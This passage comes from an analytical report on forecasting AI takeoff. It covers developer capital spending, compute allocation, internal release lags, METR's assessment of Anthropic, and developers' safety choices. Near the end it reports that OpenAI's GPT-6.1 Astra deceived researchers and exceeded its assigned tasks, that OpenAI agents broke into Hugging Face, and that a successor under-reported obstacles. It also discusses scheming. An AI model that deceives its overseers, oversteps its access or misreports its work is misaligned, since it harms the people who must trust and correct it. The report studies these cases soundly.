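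GATE calculated what an ideal planner would invest, given how productive AI will be. Wachter and Wachter instead infer the size of a jump in AI productivity from the growth in companies' stock of equipment. In their model, companies add equipment until the next dollar earns only the required return. If AI suddenly becomes more productive, existing equipment earns more than that, and companies keep building until their stock has grown by the same factor as productivity.

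They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the stock was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies spend $2,452 billion, partly to enlarge the stock by a factor m and partly to replace what wears out:

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452

This gives m ≈ 2.7, so the AI sector must have become about 170 percent more productive to justify the spending. In a conversation with The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter compared this with a typical productivity increase of 5 percent, though the boom is limited to one part of the economy.

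In the model, this boom alone adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and raises the AI sector from roughly 3 to 8 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter add a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both happen, GDP is 58 points higher and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy.

Only the 5-point figure comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent maximum uncertainty, so the top of their range depends on an assumption about future breakthroughs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, treats the 5-point case as the most useful for decisions and the others as tail scenarios, although the chance of at least one more boom in the model is 75 percent. The economist Daron Acemoglu added up the tasks AI could do and estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over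 ten years, far below even the low case.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The 2.7 figure is fairly robust to errors in the data. The same equation would give 2.3 if equipment lasted six years instead of four, and 3.0 if it lasted three. It would give 2.4 if spending in 2027 stayed at its 2026 level.

The productivity jump inferred from spending depends on whether companies are building for the AI they have or the AI they expect. Wachter and Wachter assume that the spending responds to a jump that has already happened, but they acknowledge that companies may also be building for later AI. A company that sees an even chance of a boom next year wants more equipment this year. Under the model's own equations, the same stock of equipment would make sense if AI had become only 90 percent more productive and companies saw an even chance of another such jump within a year. Data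 on total spending fit both explanations, which have very different implications for takeoff.

A fall in the return investors require could also explain part of the spending. If the required return had dropped from 15 to 10 percent during the boom, the implied productivity factor would be 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think required returns rose, if anything, though.

Rivalry is harder to account for. In a winner-take-all race, several companies may build for a market that only one can win, so their combined spending exceeds what any consistent set of beliefs would justify. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the calculation still implies a boom. But this check doesn't account for defensive spending. A company that builds to keep its existing customers may not expect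 AI to be especially productive.

The five companies' spending also depends partly on the AI developers' own optimism. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 figure for Amazon partly on computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. If Anthropic is too optimistic, its suppliers will spend too much.

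### Interest rates and share prices

Bond prices offer a check from investors who have no stake in the AI race. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Because real rates were low at the time, the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

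In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate plus the annual chance of extinction. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone were sure that growth was about to reach 20 percent, the rate would be 21 percent. Wachter and Wachter cite a real yield of 2.7 percent on 30-year US government bonds in 2026, so investors cannot generally be certain that a boom is imminent.

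The yield cannot rule out a widespread belief that a boom is possible, because long-term interest rates are a poor way to detect moderate probabilities of transformative AI. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that, before a 30-year bond pays out, AI will either make them so rich that the money hardly matters or kill them. They will then pay about 10 percent less for the bond, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield over 30 years. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points.

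Uncertainty further weakens the signal from interest rates, because people save more when they are unsure about the future. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by three. Windfall Trust contrasts this model, which includes only AI's benefits, with a 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues. In that paper, AI has a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the extra return from shares, partly because misaligned AI could destroy the value of companies.

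*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. But the study covered a limited number of releases, and other news also moves bond markets.

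Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026, annual dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were about 1 percent of the index's price. If investors require a return of 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year to provide the rest, which in the model implies a 4 percent annual chance of another AI boom. If investors require only 6 percent, the chance is about 3 percent. The calculation leaves out share buybacks, another way companies return cash to shareholders, so it probably overstates the growth investors expect.

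Share prices may influence spending as well as reflect beliefs about it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how sensitive companies' shares were to AI in September 2025 and compared this with the companies' later investment. Companies whose sensitivity was one standard deviation higher later spent about 9.6 percent more on capital, controlling for their spending the year before. Investors may have correctly identified the companies with the best uses for AI, or investors' enthusiasm for AI may have made it easier for these companies to raise money.

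### How developers divide compute

AI developers' spending shows their priorities more directly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research compute went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of released models.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 covers the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135 percent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives total compute spending for both periods.

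| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Everything else | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

"Everything else" is mostly research, but can include free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Kahn describes a separate figure of $9.7 billion as spending on computing for research and development, which cannot be right because the figure exceeds Anthropic's total compute spending. R&D World treats it as the whole research and development budget, which would include salaries.

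A developer may be unable to switch all the compute that serves its customers to research. Anthropic sells Claude partly through cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the chips its cloud partners use to run its models. This is another reason to doubt the 95 percent research share that Gan's model produces under intense competition.

### Whether customers have squeezed research

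Leicht predicted that customers would bid for scarce compute and leave less for research. But at Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell in the year to mid-2026, even though revenue rose fourteenfold. Spending on all other uses of compute rose fivefold. The company could afford this because it earned far more from each unit of compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that compute cost $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026.

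Anthropic also seems to protect compute for research deliberately. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's summary, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The summary also attributes customers' usage limits to this policy, but that is its writer's inference.

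Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that the company's compute spending rose 78 percent from the previous quarter, to $9.9 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue rose 47 percent. About half of the spending was on short-term compute, which cost more than usual. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links these purchases to the company's return to an operating loss after its first quarterly profit.

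Anthropic thus chose to pay for more compute instead of making its researchers and customers compete for what it had. It is unclear from the quarterly totals whether researchers or customers used the extra chips. But METR was studying the company's faster research during part of that quarter, so the purchases are consistent with Tadepalli's suspicion that researchers had received more compute for experiments. Anthropic also cut its prices, which reduced third-quarter revenue by an estimated $600 million. If customers had been crowding out its research, Anthropic would have had more reason to raise prices.

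Cheaper models have helped as well. Leicht assumed that the price of using AI falls about threefold a year, but Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about thirteenfold. Customers benefit less than this suggests because many switch to the newest model as soon as it comes out.

The leading developers can also gain compute by outbidding companies that use it for other purposes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer with enough money can therefore add chips faster than factories produce them. Forecasts that tie a developer's compute to world chip production could miss several months of growth.

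### AI's share of research work

Developers also reveal what they expect from AI by how much of their own research they assign to it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led.

Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. This let it assess far more work than human reviewers could, but a model may be too generous to work led by a similar model. If so, the estimated growth would be more reliable than the estimated level, provided that the raters and the kinds of work stayed the same. Anthropic also published the figure shortly before it sold shares to the public, when it had a strong incentive to show that automation was advancing.

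The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If people led as much work as before and Claude's 26 percent were all additional, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times its earlier level. Claude could speed up research by more than that if it also helped with the work people led, or by less if it took over easy tasks that contributed little. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is a better measure of the speedup.

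The two published figures are also a weak basis for extrapolation. If the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August, it reaches 95 percent in about March 2027. Lifland and colleagues, who also extrapolated from Anthropic's figures, forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for late 2027. The last few percent may include the hardest decisions, such as which research direction to pursue, and the early growth provides no evidence about how long those will take.

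Figures for code are more striking but less informative. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude handled more than 80 percent of the company's production code and that engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported that Claude's share had passed 90 percent by September, according to the company's filing. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast, most of the extra code cannot have produced a proportional gain in research.

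These figures add to the evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation would come first. Anthropic has also begun to use AI in hardware development. Sacra cites a report that a 15-person team is using Claude to help design a custom chip, though the report includes no estimate of the time saved.

### When finance tightens

Developers can act on their beliefs only while someone funds them, and in autumn 2026 investors became more reluctant to do so. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI data centres, fell more than 30 percent in October. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value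 over October and November.

The November drop in share prices came on the same day that METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The drop was therefore not a judgement on AI's progress, which can continue while investors grow more doubtful that the companies building AI will profit.

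Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic, the strongest developer, was still able to sell about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. A sell-off is a greater risk to developers with weaker finances. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI's 2025 costs were $34 billion and its revenue was $13 billion.

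Anthropic's commitments will nevertheless become hard to meet if its growth stops. It has promised to spend $895 billion, by the broad count in its amended filing, which includes leases. Of this, $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and another $378 billion by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the $378 billion comes to about $116 billion a year, more than Sacra's $80 billion estimate of the company's current annualised revenue. But Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit before it sold shares to the public. That would cover about 20 months of these payments even if its revenue covered only its other expenses.

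A financing squeeze would therefore slow takeoff mainly if it came early. In Gan's race model, a takeoff that lasts 18 months with growing compute would last nearly 32 months if developers could add no chips after the first day. If the money ran out after a year, when developers had already quadrupled their compute, takeoff would last just over 19 months.

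## When developers release models and when they keep them internal

A developer that has trained a stronger model must decide who may use it. It can sell the model to everyone or only to selected customers, publish it for anyone to download, or keep it for its own staff. These decisions affect how fast AI progresses. They also affect how well outsiders can follow that progress, because forecasters mostly measure released models.

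### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue. For the developer in the earlier example, whose revenue grows fourfold a year, selling every model six weeks late would lower revenue at any given date by about 15 percent. A release also shows investors that the technology works, brings in users whose requests expose the model's faults, and attracts researchers who want people to use what they build.

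Developers also have reasons to keep a model internal. Once it is released, rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Criminals can misuse the model, and courts may hold the developer liable for the harm. Serving millions of users takes chips away from research. If the model is good at AI research, releasing it also helps every competitor do that research better.

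These incentives are likely to change in different ways as models get better at AI research:

| Incentive | Favours | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Release | Stronger, because the same models can do more paid work |
| Investors | Release | Weaker once a developer has secured its chips |
| Users and their data | Release | Weaker if AI can create its own training tasks |
| Talent | Release | Weaker as AI does more of the researchers' work |
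| Copying by rivals | Waiting | Stronger, because a copied model speeds up rivals' research |
| Misuse and liability | Waiting | Stronger, unless safeguards improve as fast |
| Scarce compute | Waiting | Stronger, because each chip is worth more in research |
| Private research lead | Waiting | Stronger, because the lead helps to produce the next model |

Most of the changes favour delaying release, so a forecaster should expect developers to keep their best models internal for longer as AI takes over research. The need for revenue is the main exception, and it could outweigh the rest at a company with large compute bills. A developer can compromise by selling a weaker version of its best model.

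### *AI 2027* and the financing objection

*AI 2027* predicts that the leading developer will use its strongest models internally first. The fictional OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, releases Agent-1 after competitors' public models have caught up with its predecessor. The next model, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps it internal in early 2027. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the company really wants to concentrate on research. In July 2027, with rivals catching up and lobbying for regulation, it releases a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, which was its best model when built.

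*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how such a lead could widen without outsiders noticing. A developer uses its best model to automate research and so gets the next model sooner. It then uses that model for research too, and each round speeds up the next, while competitors and the public have only older models. Outsiders have usually been able to follow AI progress through public releases, but in this scenario most of the progress would happen between releases.

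In a simple example, two developers each make one unit of progress a month without AI's help, and the follower starts three units behind. The leader keeps its newest model internal and uses it to speed up its research by 50 percent, while the follower's own model gives a speedup of only 20 percent. After a year the leader has advanced 18 units and the follower 14.4, so the gap has grown to 6.6 units. If the leader had released its model immediately and the follower had used it equally well, the gap would have stayed at three.

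The follower probably could not use a released model as well as the leader could. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the compute that outside users have. Release would then narrow the leader's advantage without removing it, so the leader would lose less by releasing.

The opposing prediction is that developers must deploy their models widely to pay for further growth. Leicht argues a version of this, saying that investors will want proof of AI's real-world effects before they provide ever larger sums. But a developer can give investors some of that proof without releasing its best model. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Raising money gave Anthropic a reason to disclose what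 was happening internally, which it could do without giving customers access to its newest model.

Under both predictions, a developer may delay a release for a few weeks to test the model. The predictions differ on long delays, particularly for models that greatly speed up research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it 42 days later, on April 7. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks when it was announced, so the first outside users got access much less than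 42 days after Anthropic began using it.

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It provided up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

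Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky model. Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

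Anthropic's next steps are consistent with that explanation. On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, it released one new model in two versions, according to MythOS, an unofficial wiki. Approved users got Claude Mythos 5, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests to an older model. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, blocking fewer requests from those who qualify.

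Misuse may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, including distillation attempts and questions about cybersecurity and biology, which suggests that Anthropic also worried about copying. But it gave Mythos Preview to Google, a direct competitor, so it can hardly have been trying to hide the model from all its rivals. Scarce compute is harder to rule out, because serving about 50 organisations takes far fewer chips than serving the general public. Input to Fable 5.1, the public version released in September, costs $10 per million tokens, well below the Preview's $25. The lower price could mean that the newer model is cheaper to run, or that Anthropic accepted a smaller profit on it.

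Anthropic's researchers had the model before most of the world did, whatever the reason for the delay. But a developer's reason for holding back a model helps predict when it will release the next one. A developer worried about misuse will probably release a model when its safeguards are ready, while one protecting a research lead will probably wait until a rival catches up.

### How long models stay internal

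Several other cases have known dates. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before the public did, and Voice Engine, OpenAI's tool for imitating a person's voice. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

| Model | Inside the company | Outside access | Lag | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months | Public |
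| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | About a year | A small group of partners; announced in March 2024 |
| o3 | By December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | At least 117 days | Public; safety testers could apply earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 42 days | Approved organisations, some of them earlier |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | September–October 2026 | None by November 5, 2026 | Unknown | Internal |

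The lag between a model's first internal use and its release depends on what counts as a release. For Mythos Preview, it was less than 42 days to the first partner's access and 42 days to the announcement. The general public never got access to Mythos Preview. It got Fable 5 instead, 105 days after Mythos Preview was first used internally.

The table gives little support to the idea that lags lengthen as models get better at research. GPT-4's lag was longer than Mythos Preview's, although GPT-4 could do much less AI research. OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors in 2022, while Anthropic had close competitors in 2026, so competition may explain the difference better than research ability. But the table includes only dates that developers chose to disclose. It would omit a model that a developer used for a year and never mentioned, so the true lags may be longer.

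Anthropic's recent releases are a closer test of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds a model that triples the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra's reasoning implies that by October 2026 Anthropic's software was improving two to three times as fast as before, yet the company had released Fable 5.1 for general sale in September. This favours the financing argument, at least for a developer with strong rivals and large payments due. OpenBrain can wait because its rivals are further behind and it needs immediate revenue less. A company that gained such a position might behave as the scenario predicts.

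### What METR learned about unreleased models

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public measurement of the gap between internal and released models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article on METR's findings, reports that in September or October Anthropic finished training a model that METR calls Model 4. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was already public.

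The gap of 4.1 points can be converted into time. In August, the AI Futures Project put current growth on the Epoch index at 15 points a year. If a point on Anthropic's index means about the same, then

4.1 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 3.3 months.

The gap would be shorter at Anthropic's faster recent pace. The restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5, two points below the public Opus 5.5, so restricted models are not always the strongest.

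METR could not fully check these figures because its staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They still saw far more than evaluators usually do. For the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to test the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also edit METR's published summary.

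Short tests can show that a model is strong without showing how fast its developer is progressing. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR thought the results were consistent with progress that was roughly on trend. It did not find that progress had accelerated until five months later, after studying Anthropic's internal data.

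Information about the pace of research can lag too. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

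METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review appeared on November 5, so the public learned of this possibility 113 days after July 15.

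### Open weights as a strategy

Instead of only selling access to a model, a developer can publish its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. The developer gives up most of its control over the price, because any cloud company can offer the same model. The developer also cannot withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In return, it gains users without supplying the chips to run the model for them, and programmers elsewhere build tools for it. Publishing the weights can also weaken rivals that charge for a similar model.

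Publishing a model means giving up some revenue in exchange for attention, which suits followers better than leaders. A follower has less revenue to lose and needs the attention more, while a leader would give competitors its main advantage. Based on incentives alone, a forecaster would expect developers to publish less as they approach the frontier.

In November 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while another Chinese company, Alibaba, withheld those of Qwen4-Max. As a start-up, Moonshot has much to gain if programmers adopt its model and build on it. But publishing the weights left it with less control over misuse, because users can remove a safeguard that Anthropic could enforce on its own servers.

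Alibaba probably had a commercial motive for withholding its weights, since it owns a large cloud business and can earn more from a model that customers cannot get elsewhere. The decision also fits the prediction that developers become more closed near the frontier. However, it was not a change of policy, because Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing many of its smaller ones. The contrast with Moonshot suggests that forecasters should not assume all Chinese developers share one release strategy.

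Outsiders can test an open-weight model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, which helps them follow AI progress. But open-weight models are some way behind the frontier. In August, the AI Futures Project cited a gap of about seven months between the leading American and Chinese models on the Epoch index. If the American leader also had an internal model three months ahead of its public one, that model would be about ten months ahead of the best public Chinese model. The gap between the two countries' internal models could be smaller or larger, depending on what Chinese developers were holding back.

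### Following a takeoff through public models

A constant lag does not distort the measured growth rate in the long run. If developers always release models three months late, any acceleration shows up in public models three months late. But the amount of progress hidden by the lag grows as research speeds up. Gan's equations for an 18-month takeoff imply that a lag would hide these shares of the whole capability scale from the public:

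| Lag | Hidden after 6 months | Hidden after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 3% | 31% |
| 3 months | 6% | 51% |
| 6 months | 10% | 71% |

A lag as short as Mythos Preview's would hardly matter early in such a takeoff, but by the end the public would be using a model less than 70 percent of the way up the scale while the developer had one at the top. With GPT-4's lag, the public model would be less than a third of the way up. These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that AI makes research ten times as fast by the end, but in any takeoff that speeds up, the same lag leaves the public further behind as progress gets faster.

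A changing lag also distorts the trend. If developers doubled their pace but let the lag grow from two months to eight over a year, that year's public releases would cover only six months of frontier progress. Six months at double speed equals a year at the old speed, so a forecaster who fitted a curve to public models would see no acceleration. If the lag instead fell from six months to three over a year, public releases would cover 15 months of progress and make the pace look 25 percent too fast.

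The actual effect at Anthropic seems to have been smaller so far. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. A forecaster with the lower figure would have seen most of the acceleration, though data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos. Kinniment and colleagues based their November evaluation on public models, so even with better tests they would have measured the frontier late.

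The AI Futures Project now estimates uplift from public and internal models separately. Forecasters could also ask developers when each model entered internal use and how it scored on a standard index. Neither answer would reveal how the developer built the model. The dates would help rival developers hold back together, which is harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model when progress is hidden. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing only before public release misses any harm a model does while its developer is using it privately.

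Keeping models internal also makes forecasts harder to score. In an essay on Anthropic's predictions, Redwood Research treats the company's forecast as clearly false if AI does not seem able to automate AI research, among other things, by the start of July 2027. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge this fairly easily, but everyone else might have to wait for a release to find out.

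## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

A developer that delays a model gives up revenue and part of its lead, so its delays are better evidence of how much it values safety than its promises are. A simple race model, in which each company cares only about profit and cannot rely on its rivals, predicts that developers will accept short delays and rules that bind everyone, but will refuse any delay long enough to make them lose their position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that held back alone for half a year would therefore probably fall behind.

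### A prediction from January 2025

Most explanations of what developers did came afterwards, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a prediction in advance, in January 2025. It concerned high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, auditable arguments that an AI system, given how the company uses it, is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He suggested a standard of total risk below about 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime, and gave companies less than a 20 percent chance of meeting such a standard if within four years they built AI that outperforms top human experts. He also thought no company was likely to hold back on its own just because it couldn't meet the standard.

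Greenblatt argued, partly on technical grounds, that a company would have to protect its models from the best hackers of the most capable states. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he considered unlikely, he might still put the probability of scheming at 3 percent. Reaching 0.25 percent would take a further twelvefold reduction. Earlier AI systems could help, but he optimistically estimated that they would add only about six years' worth of work. Five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold and would need safety cases of their own.

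Greenblatt also argued that companies have an incentive not to pause, because a pause long enough to produce a safety case would probably last many years and would end the company's place at the frontier. He expected company leaders to reason, too, that a responsible developer does more good by staying in the race, where it can use its models to reduce the risk from others, and he largely agreed. A company might therefore race because it wants money or because it distrusts its rivals, and outsiders would see the same behaviour in either case.

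Greenblatt's main prediction cannot be tested until somebody builds top-expert-dominating AI, but he also predicted that companies would delay only briefly for safety, and so far he has been right. Part of his evidence against coordination was that hardly any company publicly showed interest in it. That evidence is weaker now, because by September 2026 the leaders of four companies had called for a slowdown.

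### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help, a concern similar to Greenblatt's point about hackers. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was the leading developer and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

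Anthropic repeated the argument in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that one developer could pause more easily than many, but thought a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Its condition for stopping was that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" did the same (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI instead argued that week, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

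The race model fits this case well. A promise to pause unilaterally requires no sacrifice while the danger is distant, and a profit-seeking company has most reason to drop the promise when it might soon have to keep it. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise. Greenblatt had pointed out that a company could bind itself more firmly by stating its policy clearly and asking employees to hold it to that policy, and that no company had done so.

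Anthropic may also have sincerely concluded that its old requirements were impossible to meet, or that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Critics suspect instead that it offered to stop on a condition it never expected anyone to meet. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic should accept burdensome steps that make a joint slowdown more likely, such as letting outsiders check its work, if competition is the only obstacle, and resist them if the condition was an excuse. It has since let outside evaluators in, which counts somewhat in its favour, although it also redacted much of what they found.

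### The model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI's researchers found that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive them and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

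OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the successor did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The successor took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work. OpenAI may therefore have wanted a new model to be roughly as safe as the one already on sale, rather than to meet a fixed standard.

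A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is bad at handling tasks without human help. That was supposed to be GPT-6.1 Astra's main improvement.

OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. If OpenAI had released a model despite knowing that it exceeded its instructions, a court could more easily have found any resulting harm foreseeable. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit came too late to explain the September decision, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated the risk.

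Restraint for its own sake is harder to establish. The best evidence would be whether OpenAI also stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research. A model unfit for sale can still speed up its developer's work, so withholding it from customers could cost revenue without slowing takeoff. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is more informative. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier-model development. That affected research as well as sales, though it followed a public failure that any company would have had to investigate.

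If a model fails alignment tests in ways that customers would notice, a forecaster should expect its release to slip by weeks, largely regardless of OpenAI's motive. The motive does matter for predicting what OpenAI would do about a fault that no customer would notice and no court could trace.

### September 2026

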